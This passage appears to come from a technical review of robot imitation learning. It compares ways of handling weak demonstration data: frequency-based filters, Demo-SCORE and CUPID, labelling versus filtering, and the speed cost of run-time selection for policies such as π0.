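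| DemInf | None | None | Two small networks, then retraining |
| Demo-SCORE | Success or failure of each attempt | Often under 100 | A small classifier, then retraining |
| CUPID | Success or failure of each attempt | 25 to 100 in these tests | About as much as training the policy, then retraining |

The three remedies that need neither labels nor attempts all rely on some form of frequency or consistency, so they cannot detect mistakes that many demonstrations share. They also save fewer attempts than they seem to, because checking whether they helped still takes attempts on the robot. Demo-SCORE and CUPID can reuse attempts that an engineer would have run anyway to evaluate the first policy.

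Filtering discards a weak demonstration entirely, including any recovery from a mistake, whereas labelling keeps it in training, which is how the tagged versions of $\pi_{0.7}$ could keep improving as weaker data was added. Labelling or selection at run time therefore seems better than filtering for a task like nut fitting, where nearly every demonstration contributes something. For a habit that makes the policy fail every time, such as sliding the unbalanced bin, there would have been no better sample to select, so changing the data was the more direct solution.

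Run-time selection also slows the robot at every decision. Hong and colleagues' full system, including its continued training, took about three times as long per step as the plain model. Filtering is done only once, and a smaller model can do most of the computation. Agia and colleagues chose demonstrations with a small diffusion policy and found that fine-tuning the much larger $\pi_0$ on them improved it too. The larger model's broad earlier training had not prevented bad demonstrations from hurting its performance.
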